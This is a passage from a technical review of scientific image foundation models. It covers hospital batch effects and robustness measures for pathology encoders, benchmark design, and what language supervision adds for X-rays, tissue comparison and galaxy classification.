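Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested nine tissue encoders on lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals and lung cancer slides from five sources. For each encoder, they trained a simple classifier to predict each tile's source from its embedding. On the lymph nodes, a linear classifier was almost always right. On the lung slides, it was over 90% accurate for most encoders. Stain normalisation, which recolours every tile to match a common standard, lowered accuracy, but for most encoders it stayed above 97% on the lymph nodes and 80% on the lung slides.

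An encoder could contain this information harmlessly, so the team also tested whether it leads to wrong diagnoses. They trained linear classifiers to separate tumour from normal tissue on 30,000 lymph-node tiles. In the balanced version, each hospital supplied equal numbers of both. In the most extreme version, one hospital supplied all the tumour tiles and the other all the normal ones, and the test tiles had the opposite arrangement. Accuracy fell from over 90% with balanced training to between 20% and 50% in the extreme case, which is worse than guessing, because the classifier had learned to recognise the hospital. Stain normalisation raised the accuracy, but not to the level of chance.

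Real collections are rarely this lopsided, but milder imbalances are common because a specialist cancer centre supplies more tumours than a general hospital. Accuracy dropped clearly even when five-sixths of the tumour tiles came from one hospital and five-sixths of the normal tiles from the other.

### The Robustness Index

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) proposes a way to compare the influence of biology and hospital on an encoder's output without training a classifier. It takes the 50 nearest neighbours of every tile and divides the number that show the same kind of tissue by the number that come from the same hospital. A ratio above 1 means that biology has more influence than the hospital on which tiles are neighbours. Of ten encoders, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with 1.2. For Phikon-v2, which scored 0.74,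 more than 95% of the closest neighbours that led to a tile being misclassified came from the same hospital as that tile, compared with 20% expected by chance.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, refined the index for PathoROB, the benchmark on which scores rose so sharply with the number of training slides. Their version ignores neighbours that match in both respects or in neither, because these do not show whether tissue or hospital brought the tiles together. For tile $i$, let $\mathrm{SO}_i$ be the number of neighbours with the same tissue from another hospital, and $\mathrm{OS}_i$ the number with other tissue from the same hospital. The index is

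$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{SO}_i}{\sum_i(\mathrm{SO}_i+\mathrm{OS}_i)}$$

and runs from 0 (only the hospital matters) to 1 (only the tissue matters). Suppose that we look at the ten nearest neighbours of three tumour tiles from hospital A:

| Neighbours | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Normal, hospital A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
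| Normal, hospital B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The new index uses only the two middle rows, which contain 4 tumour neighbours from the other hospital and 3 normal neighbours from the same hospital, so it is 4/7, or 0.57. The original ratio would be 25 neighbours of the same tissue to 24 from the same hospital, or 1.04. Tile 3 adds nothing to the new index, although all its neighbours come from its own hospital.

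The PathoROB benchmark covers 28 kinds of tissue from 34 medical centres, and all 20 encoders it tested fell short of full robustness. Their scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and had a correlation of 0.69 with training set size, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped build PathoROB, reports that the source hospital can be identified from the encoders' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. It also describes a clearly malignant tile that a classifier confidently labelled normal because the tile came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

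### What the index leaves out

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that cases like tile 3 are the rule on Camelyon, PathoROB's lymph-node dataset. Depending on the encoder, only 10% to 46% of tiles contribute to the index, so two encoders can receive scores based on different tiles. Their alternative gives every tile a score. It finds the five nearest tiles of each informative type, however far away they are, and compares the average distances:

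$$\text{margin}=\frac{d_{\mathrm{OS}}-d_{\mathrm{SO}}}{d_{\mathrm{OS}}+d_{\mathrm{SO}}}$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{SO}}$ is the distance to the same tissue from another hospital, and $d_{\mathrm{OS}}$ is the distance to other tissue from the same hospital. A margin of 0.20 means that the misleading tiles (other tissue, same hospital) are 1.5 times as far away as the helpful ones. A negative margin means that the misleading tiles are closer.

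The table gives their results on Camelyon for six of the 20 tissue encoders and for a DINOv2 model trained on photographs. The accuracy columns show how well a nearest-neighbour classifier identifies the tissue and the hospital.

| Encoder | Tumour or normal | Which hospital | Robustness Index | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.806 | 0.20 |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.662 | 0.20 |
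| UNI-2 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.515 | 0.04 |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.108 | −0.03 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.019 | −0.21 |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.013 | −0.44 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B (photographs) | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.561 | 0.05 |

CONCH and Hibou-L separate tumour from normal tissue equally well, but differences between hospitals barely affect CONCH's embeddings and dominate Hibou-L's. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect this. Hibou-L was trained on over a million slides, so the trend for models trained on more data to be more robust has large exceptions.

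The last row complicates claim (b), that pretraining on a field's own images gives better encoders. DINOv2, which was trained on photographs, has a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 tissue encoders, but it is the worst in the study at recognising tumours. Pretraining on tissue seems to have made both the disease and the hospital easier to read from the embedding, and for about half of these encoders the gain was larger for the hospital.

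Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated, as in the 2024 experiment. Encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on hospitals from the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on new hospitals or cohorts. But neither measure can detect a confounder that nobody has labelled, and the "hospital" label combines scanner, stain and tissue handling.

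### How far fixes go

The PathoROB study tried to reduce hospital-driven errors without changing the encoder, using stain normalisation of the images and batch correction, which adjusts the embeddings to remove differences between hospitals. Combining these methods with a more robust encoder considerably reduced the risk of such errors but did not eliminate it.

Changing the encoder itself works better. The label-free fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues, which raised the index of all ten encoders, also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied none for the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, an automatic grouping of Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph-node images from five such hospitals agreed with the hospital of origin (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but not at all with the presence of tumour. Afterwards, its agreement was 0.01 with the hospital and 0.67 with tumour.

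Filiot and colleagues also examined where in the network the change happened, and concluded that correcting only the final embedding cannot remove the whole scanner effect. In the embeddings of H-optimus-0, each scanner did seem to shift all tiles in roughly the same direction, which suggests that subtracting the shift would be enough. But when they searched for the same piece of tissue across five scanners, fine-tuning improved the match throughout the network, with matches reaching a given quality about eight layers earlier. Phikon's index on Camelyon rose only from 0.011 to 0.244 after fine-tuning, and the team did not test whether diagnoses at a new hospital improved.

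Lighter methods may be enough for some purposes. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a small adapter with strong augmentations and found fewer traces of the source dataset in the embeddings. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, reports encouraging robustness for UNI-2, Virchow and the slide-level model TITAN, particularly when the training slides included a few with different staining. Deliberately varying the stain and scanner, as that study did, is a less severe test than making the diagnosis correlate with the hospital.

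### Did the models fail, or the tests?

When a foundation model scores no higher than an untrained network, either the model has learned nothing useful for the task or the test cannot detect what it has learned. If another encoder clearly beats the untrained controls, the test can detect useful learning, and the model's low score is evidence against it. If no encoder does, the scores are weak evidence about any of them.

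By this standard, matching compounds by mechanism is a poor test, because the best score in the table came from a random layer. RxRx3-core is a better test than it first appears. Two private Recursion encoders reached about 1.5 times the recall of every other model, so training can raise scores on it, and OpenPhenom's tie with an untrained network reflects a weakness in OpenPhenom. The private result calls for some caution because one member of the team works for Recursion, the encoders were trained on the company's own similar images, and the encoders' weights are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the gain comes from learning biology and how much from familiarity with one laboratory's images.

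Tissue encoders have learned biology. They beat every control on gene activity and separate tumour from normal tissue with over 90% accuracy. They have also learned which hospital a slide came from, and standard benchmarks rarely penalise that. *From Patches to Patients* (Boutaj, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 encoders on 16 tile-level and 42 slide-level tasks. The two sets of tasks ranked the encoders similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.925 when the tile embeddings were averaged and 0.814 when a trained network weighted the tiles. This agreement helps in choosing an encoder with less computation, but two benchmarks can agree because both miss the same problem. UNI ranked sixth on the tile tasks and CONCH eleventh, but CONCH ranks ahead of UNI on the hospital margin.

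### What a discriminating test needs

Untrained controls are the easiest addition, since any laboratory can run a network with random weights, pixel statistics and a cell count on its benchmark in an afternoon and report the gain over the best of them. Repeated experiments give an upper limit on the score. If two repeats of the same experiment agree only moderately, no encoder can be expected to score much higher, and a middling score may be close to the best possible.

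The test should also hold out whole hospitals or laboratories from both the pretraining and the labelled data. Midnight-12k, which was trained only on TCGA slides, ranked seventh of 20 by margin on Camelyon but first on PathoROB's TCGA dataset. Grisi and colleagues found signs that the overlap between pretraining and test data contributed to the higher rank, although other encoders trained on TCGA gained no such advantage.

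The correct answers used to test an encoder should come from a source other than the image, such as a measurement of gene activity or a record of which gene the researchers switched off. A label that a pathologist read from the same slide can show only whether the encoder agrees with the pathologist. Independent answers can also be incomplete, since two genes may be related even if the literature doesn't link them.

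Finally, tests need to deliberately vary nuisance factors, such as staining and scanner, while the biology stays fixed. The PLISM dataset contains nearly identical slices of 46 kinds of tissue, prepared under 13 staining conditions and imaged on 7 scanners, giving 91 versions of each tissue. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) simulates staining changes of a known size, so that the cause of a drop in accuracy is known.

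No benchmark here meets all these conditions. PathoROB includes several hospitals, but almost every encoder recognises tumours nearly perfectly on its lymph-node dataset. RxRx3-core has independent answers, but its data come from a single laboratory. JUMP-CP may be the easiest to improve, because seven laboratories have already imaged the same eight compounds. A stricter version would search for each profile's matches only among profiles from the other six laboratories.

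## Is self-supervision enough without labels or language?

Most scientific fields have copied a recipe that trains on images alone, but many scientific images already come with words. Radiologists write reports on X-rays, biologists write captions for their figures, and volunteers have answered millions of questions about galaxies. If encoders that learn from these words do better than encoders that ignore them, self-supervision is only part of what a field should copy.

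### X-rays with and without their reports

*Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* made this comparison with chest X-rays and their reports from the Mayo Clinic. The team continued pretraining two existing encoders on sets of 30,000 to 3.5 million of these images. RAD-DINO, with 87 million parameters, had originally learned from X-rays alone by DINOv2's method. MedImageInsight (MI2), with 360 million, had learned mainly by CLIP's method, which gives an image and its own text similar embeddings and pushes mismatched pairs apart. After this further pretraining, the team froze each encoder and fitted a small classifier for 20 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib.

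To describe how the average precision grows with the number of images $x$, they fitted

$$f(x)=\alpha x^{k}$$

and found $k=0.012$ for MI2 and $0.004$ for RAD-DINO. They conclude that MI2 scales about three times better, which is true, but both curves are nearly flat. Doubling the data raises MI2's score by less than one per cent of its value. By the same formula, raising it by a tenth would take about 2,800 times as much data, or some ten billion X-rays. The curves also mix two effects, because the training time grew with the data, from 20 minutes to 41 hours.

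The table compares the encoders before and after training on all 3.5 million images. One version of MI2 also received labels listing the lines and tubes, such as catheters and chest drains, visible in each X-ray.

| Task | MI2, as released | MI2, reports | MI2, reports and tube labels | RAD-DINO, as released | RAD-DINO, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 findings (average precision) | 50.3 | 52.8 | 52.7 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
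| Is a mediastinal drain present? (average precision) | 83.1 | 85.9 | 86.7 | 82.8 | 86.2 |
| Outlining lines and tubes (Hausdorff distance, lower is better) | 54.1 | 41.1 | 36.5 | 33.7 | 25.8 |
| Reporting misplaced tubes (F1) | 29.8 | 33.2 | 37.2 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| Seven findings, X-rays from Vietnam (average precision) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 60.2 | 57.7 |

The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. The figures here are means over four types of tube, because the average printed in the paper repeats the values for one type. For the fourth row, the team connected each encoder to a language model that writes reports and checked whether the reports mentioned misplaced tubes.

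Training on reports helped most with the findings radiologists write about. Reports often mention tubes only briefly and leave out where the tip lies. RAD-DINO was trained to predict hidden patches of an image from visible ones, which the team thinks taught it to follow thin structures across the image. On photographs, too, DINOv3's advantage over caption-trained models was in outlining objects.

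GPT-4o extracted the tube labels from the same reports that MI2 was already training on, so they contained no new information about the images. Adding them still cut MI2's outlining error by about a tenth and improved its reporting of misplaced tubes. Evidently, training can make little use of a fact in the text, and a short list of labels can help the model learn it.

The comparison between MI2 and RAD-DINO is harder to interpret because MI2 has four times as many parameters and a different architecture. The findings test also favoured MI2, since GPT-4o extracted the correct answers from Mayo reports as well. On the Vietnamese X-rays, which radiologists labelled directly, RAD-DINO as released matched the best version of MI2. Training RAD-DINO on Mayo images then made it perform worse on these X-rays.

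In the study, continued pretraining on only 30,000 Mayo images made MI2 significantly better than its released version at recognising findings, while RAD-DINO needed 100,000. Both models needed a million images to improve significantly at describing findings in written reports. The 30,000 figure therefore applies to a hospital that wants to classify findings in its own X-rays.

### One network, five kinds of supervision

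A fairer test of language would train the same network on the same images and change only the training objective. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues did this with 121,135 chest X-rays (*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, 2026). They started small vision transformers from DINOv3's weights and trained each for 20,000 steps on one of five objectives: rebuilding hidden patches, self-distillation, matching two views of an image, matching an image with its report, or predicting 13 labelled findings.

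Classifiers fitted on the embeddings to predict 14 findings had an average AUC of 0.825 for networks trained on reports and 0.797 for networks trained on labels, even though the labels covered 13 of the 14 findings. The image-only methods all scored lower, and matching two views scored lowest at 0.734. This is the clearest evidence here that language adds something images alone do not provide.

It comes from a fairly small experiment, though, and image-only methods may need more data. In a separate comparison of 18 public encoders, RAD-DINO, trained on about 840,000 X-rays, scored highest, at 0.794. The others included BiomedCLIP (0.765) and the image encoder of MedGemma, Google's medical language model, both of which learned from text. RAD-DINO had some advantage because its pretraining data included several of the collections used in the comparison.

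The study mainly examined convergence. Medical researchers had expected clinical labels and reports to move different models towards one clinically meaningful way of representing images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested this by measuring Huh and colleagues' neighbour overlap, with ten neighbours, between pairs of networks that differed only in their random seed.

| Training goal | Share of neighbours in common |
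|---|---|
| Predict 13 labelled findings | 0.062 |
| Rebuild hidden patches | 0.411 |
| Self-distillation | 0.571 |
| Match two views | 0.606 |
| Match image and report | 0.653 |

Two networks trained on the same labels agreed on fewer than one in ten of an image's neighbours in the embedding. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that training on a list of 13 findings determines only the few directions in the embedding that separate those findings and lets the others vary by chance, whereas reports differ for almost every image and so constrain where each one sits. They did not test this explanation in the trained networks. Labels also gave the least agreement on tissue images, but that gap nearly disappeared with a larger network.

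Agreement was no guide to accuracy. Matching two views produced the second most consistent networks and the least accurate ones, so a field cannot take convergence between its encoders as a sign that they have found the right representation. Nor does disagreement mean that the encoders contain different information. Suppose that a hospital has a classifier for an old encoder and wants to use a new one. It can fit a matrix $M$ that turns new embeddings into old ones,

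$$\min_M \sum_i \left\| M\,e_{\text{new}}(x_i)-e_{\text{old}}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

on X-rays without labels, and then apply the old classifier. With 4,096 X-rays, the transferred classifiers kept on average 98.7% of their AUC. Public encoders shared only 0.091 of their neighbours, yet most of what they recorded about findings was the same up to a linear change.

A doctor searching for similar cases would see an image's nearest neighbours, so how an encoder arranges images still matters. For each of 300 sets of three X-rays, a radiologist chose which of two candidates was clinically more similar to the first image. The 18 public encoders matched that choice between 43% and 51% of the time, and none was significantly better than guessing. Training on labelled findings did not help. The question was often ambiguous, since only 77 of the sets contained exactly one candidate that shared a finding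 with the first image. Still, a second radiologist made the same choice on 73 of 100 sets.

### Comparing tissue from different hospitals

Pathology now has a similar three-image test with known correct answers. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* introduced the MOSAIC benchmark to compare pathology encoders with general multimodal language models, which take both images and text and answer in words.

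Each question has a reference tile and two candidates. The correct candidate shows the same kind of tissue as the reference but comes from another slide or hospital. The wrong one shows different tissue from the same slide or hospital as the reference. An encoder's answer is the candidate whose embedding is closer to the reference's, while a language model receives all three images and picks a candidate. Guessing scores 0.50, and an encoder that groups tiles by staining will score lower because the wrong candidate always has the matching stain.

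The table gives accuracy for some of the 17 models. The first column is an easier version with all three tiles from one slide.

| Model | HER2ST, same slide | HER2ST, other slide | CCTGS, other slide | TIGER, other slide | CAMELYON16, other hospital | TCGA, other hospital | BEETLE, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| UNI-2 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
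| Midnight | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| CONCH v1.5 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2 (photographs) | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.5, image encoder only | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
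| GPT-5 Nano | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Within one slide, Virchow2 and UNI-2 score highest. Their scores drop sharply when the slide or hospital changes, as expected from the hospital signatures in their embeddings, while the language models' scores drop less. The gap between the pathology encoders and the language models is clearest on TCGA and on CAMELYON16, where the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored 0.73 and the best pathology encoder scored 0.64.

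The paper's claim that language models "consistently outperform" the specialised encoders across domains is too strong. On TIGER, every model scored below 0.50, which is worse than chance. On HER2ST, DINOv2 tied with Gemini 3 Flash, and even GPT-5 Nano's lead over DINOv2 was not statistically significant. On BEETLE, Virchow2 was level with Qwen3.5.

The prompt also told the language models to concentrate on cells and tissue structure and to ignore differences in staining, while the encoders had no equivalent instruction. When the team removed it, the language models' accuracy fell by one to four points. Gemini 3 Flash dropped to 0.67 on CAMELYON16, only just ahead of Midnight, and to 0.51 on HER2ST, behind DINOv2. The distance between two encoder embeddings weights every number equally, including those that record the stain. Subtracting each slide's average embedding before measuring distance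 might be a fair equivalent of the instruction.

Still, a language model lets users say what should count as similar, which is an advantage over a fixed embedding. A pathologist who cares about staining, for instance on slides where the colour measures a protein, could tell the model to compare staining rather than ignore it.

### A language model as a teacher for galaxies

In astronomy, general language models answer questions about images less well than a specialised network, but they can still improve that network. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A General-Purpose VLM Can Teach an Astronomy Foundation Model*, worked with Zoobot, a network pretrained on human labels from Galaxy Zoo volunteers, who answered questions about galaxies observed with several telescopes.

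They first asked three open models the Galaxy Zoo questions, such as whether a galaxy is smooth or has a disk. The best, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, was right 52% of the time on images from the ground-based Cosmic Dawn survey and 57% on images from the Euclid space telescope. Random answers would score about 34%. Versions of Qwen3.5 with 27, 35 and 122 billion parameters differed from the 9-billion-parameter version by at most 1.3 points overall, and two of the three scored lower.

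Zhang and colleagues then set aside the volunteers' labels for the training galaxies, had Qwen answer the questions instead, and trained Zoobot to imitate its answers. The questions form a tree, since it makes no sense to count the arms of a smooth galaxy. Each question $q$ therefore receives a weight equal to the probability, according to Qwen, that the earlier answers lead to it:

$$\rho_q=\prod_{(r,c)} t_{r,c}$$

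$t_{r,c}$ is the probability that Qwen assigns to answer $c$ on an earlier question $r$. If Qwen assigns 0.8 to "disk" and 0.5 to "not seen edge-on", the question about spiral arms gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Zoobot's parameters stay frozen during this stage, and a small added branch learns the corrections.

Finally, the team trained Zoobot on a limited number of the volunteers' labels. They chose the labelled galaxies either at random or by using Qwen's answers to select a varied set on which Qwen was uncertain. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent on test galaxies chosen to include many rare types. The Qwen model in the third column was fine-tuned on the galaxies selected using its own answers.

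| Survey | Labelled galaxies used | Qwen, fine-tuned | Zoobot, no teacher | Zoobot with teacher, random galaxies | Zoobot with teacher, chosen galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic Dawn | 512 | 55.6 | 60.3 | 61.9 | 66.3 |
| Cosmic Dawn | 8,192 | 57.5 | 66.5 | 69.4 | 70.7 |
| Euclid | 512 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Euclid | 8,192 | 75.2 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 93.1 |

On Cosmic Dawn, Zoobot trained with Qwen's help on 512 well-chosen labels did as well as Zoobot trained without it on sixteen times as many. Most of the gain at 512 labels came from the choice of galaxies, and less than two points came from imitating Qwen's answers. The reduction in labels was smaller on Euclid. Fine-tuned Qwen did much worse than fine-tuned Zoobot at every number of labels, so on these images the general model was better at choosing informative galaxies for people to label than at classifying them.

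### General multimodal models on medical and scientific images

*Sage-Med* (2026), the largest comparison in medicine, however, favors general models. It evaluated 77 existing models at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and found that the medical ones trailed general ones on 29 of 31 public benchmarks that combine images and text. Larger models improved mainly at text and little at perceiving images, and letting the models reason for longer did not close that gap.

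The laboratory's own model suggests that medical training can still help. Sage-Med-Preview has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. The laboratory built it by training a general scientific model, Intern-S2-Preview, further on medical images, text and questions. It averaged 58.3% on the 31 benchmarks, against 52.2% for Intern-S2-Preview and 51.0% for Hulu-Med, a medical model with 235 billion parameters. On the laboratory's private hospital benchmarks it scored 57.7%, against 51.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2-Sol. Developers usually do well on tests they assemble themselves, but the six-point gain over Intern-S2-Preview on public data is good evidence that the medical training helped.

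Specialised models also did worse than general ones on *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark whose questions combine visual evidence from experiments with experimental context. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science-specialised ones 25.0%. The newest specialised model, a larger Intern-S2, reached 29.0%. With so few specialised models, their average depends heavily on which ones the team included.

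All these models are weakest at interpreting images. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) tested models on either the written report of a chest CT or the scan itself. Gemma 4, a general model, had an AUC of 0.942 from the report and 0.732 from the scan. MedGemma, tuned on medical data, had 0.934 and 0.707. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, frozen DINOv3 with a linear classifier reached 0.798 on CT abnormalities. The tasks may not match exactly, and the classifier was trained on labelled scans, but an encoder trained on photographs without text was at least competitive with language models many times its size.

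In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven systems that patients can use today on 32 real cases, nearly all of which included an X-ray or another scan. The best two passed eight cases each, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed five. On eleven cases, all seven failed. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. Clinicians chose each case because it contained something likely to mislead a system that relies on familiar patterns, so the pass rates are a weak guide to performance on ordinary cases. The shared mistakes are more informative because they suggest that a second company's model is a poor check on the first.

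### Scale, language or both?

General multimodal models learn from images paired with text and then from examples of people's questions and answers, so their successes are not evidence that self-supervision on images is enough. Scale, language, or some mixture could explain those successes, and the evidence on each is patchy.

The best argument for scale is that general models, trained on far more varied data, beat most medical ones. Parameter counts alone explain little. Making Qwen more than ten times larger did not reliably improve its results on galaxies, and Sage-Med-Preview beat a medical model with nearly seven times as many parameters. Breadth of training data may be what matters, but the leading companies do not publish enough about their data to check.

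Language seems to help in two ways. One is as a training signal, for which the matched X-ray experiment is the best evidence. But captions alone did not make encoders robust. CONCH v1.5, which was trained on 1.26 million pairs of tissue images and captions, did no better on MOSAIC than encoders trained without text.

Language can also enter when the model is used. MOSAIC tested the image encoders of three language models separately from the complete models. Across the six cross-slide and cross-hospital tests, the complete model beat its encoder in 16 of 18 comparisons. Much of the advantage thus appeared only when a language model compared the images, following instructions. Part of it may arise simply because a language model can use every patch, while the encoder's answer depends on one summary embedding. Training a small network to compare patch embeddings without language would separate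 the two explanations.

A decisive experiment would repeat the matched design of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues at the scale of the Mayo collection, training the same network with and without reports on millions of X-rays. If the advantage from reports shrank as the data grew, language would seem to be making up for a shortage of images, whereas a steady advantage would mean that language supplies information that images alone do not.

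Even then, the answer would apply only where people write useful descriptions. Radiologists write reports as part of care, but nobody writes a paragraph about each well in a drug screen or each infrared tile. Existing captions may also omit what the instrument measured. RemoteCLIP benefited from captions of aerial photographs, but a caption written from a colour picture cannot include the shortwave infrared reading that reveals a flood.
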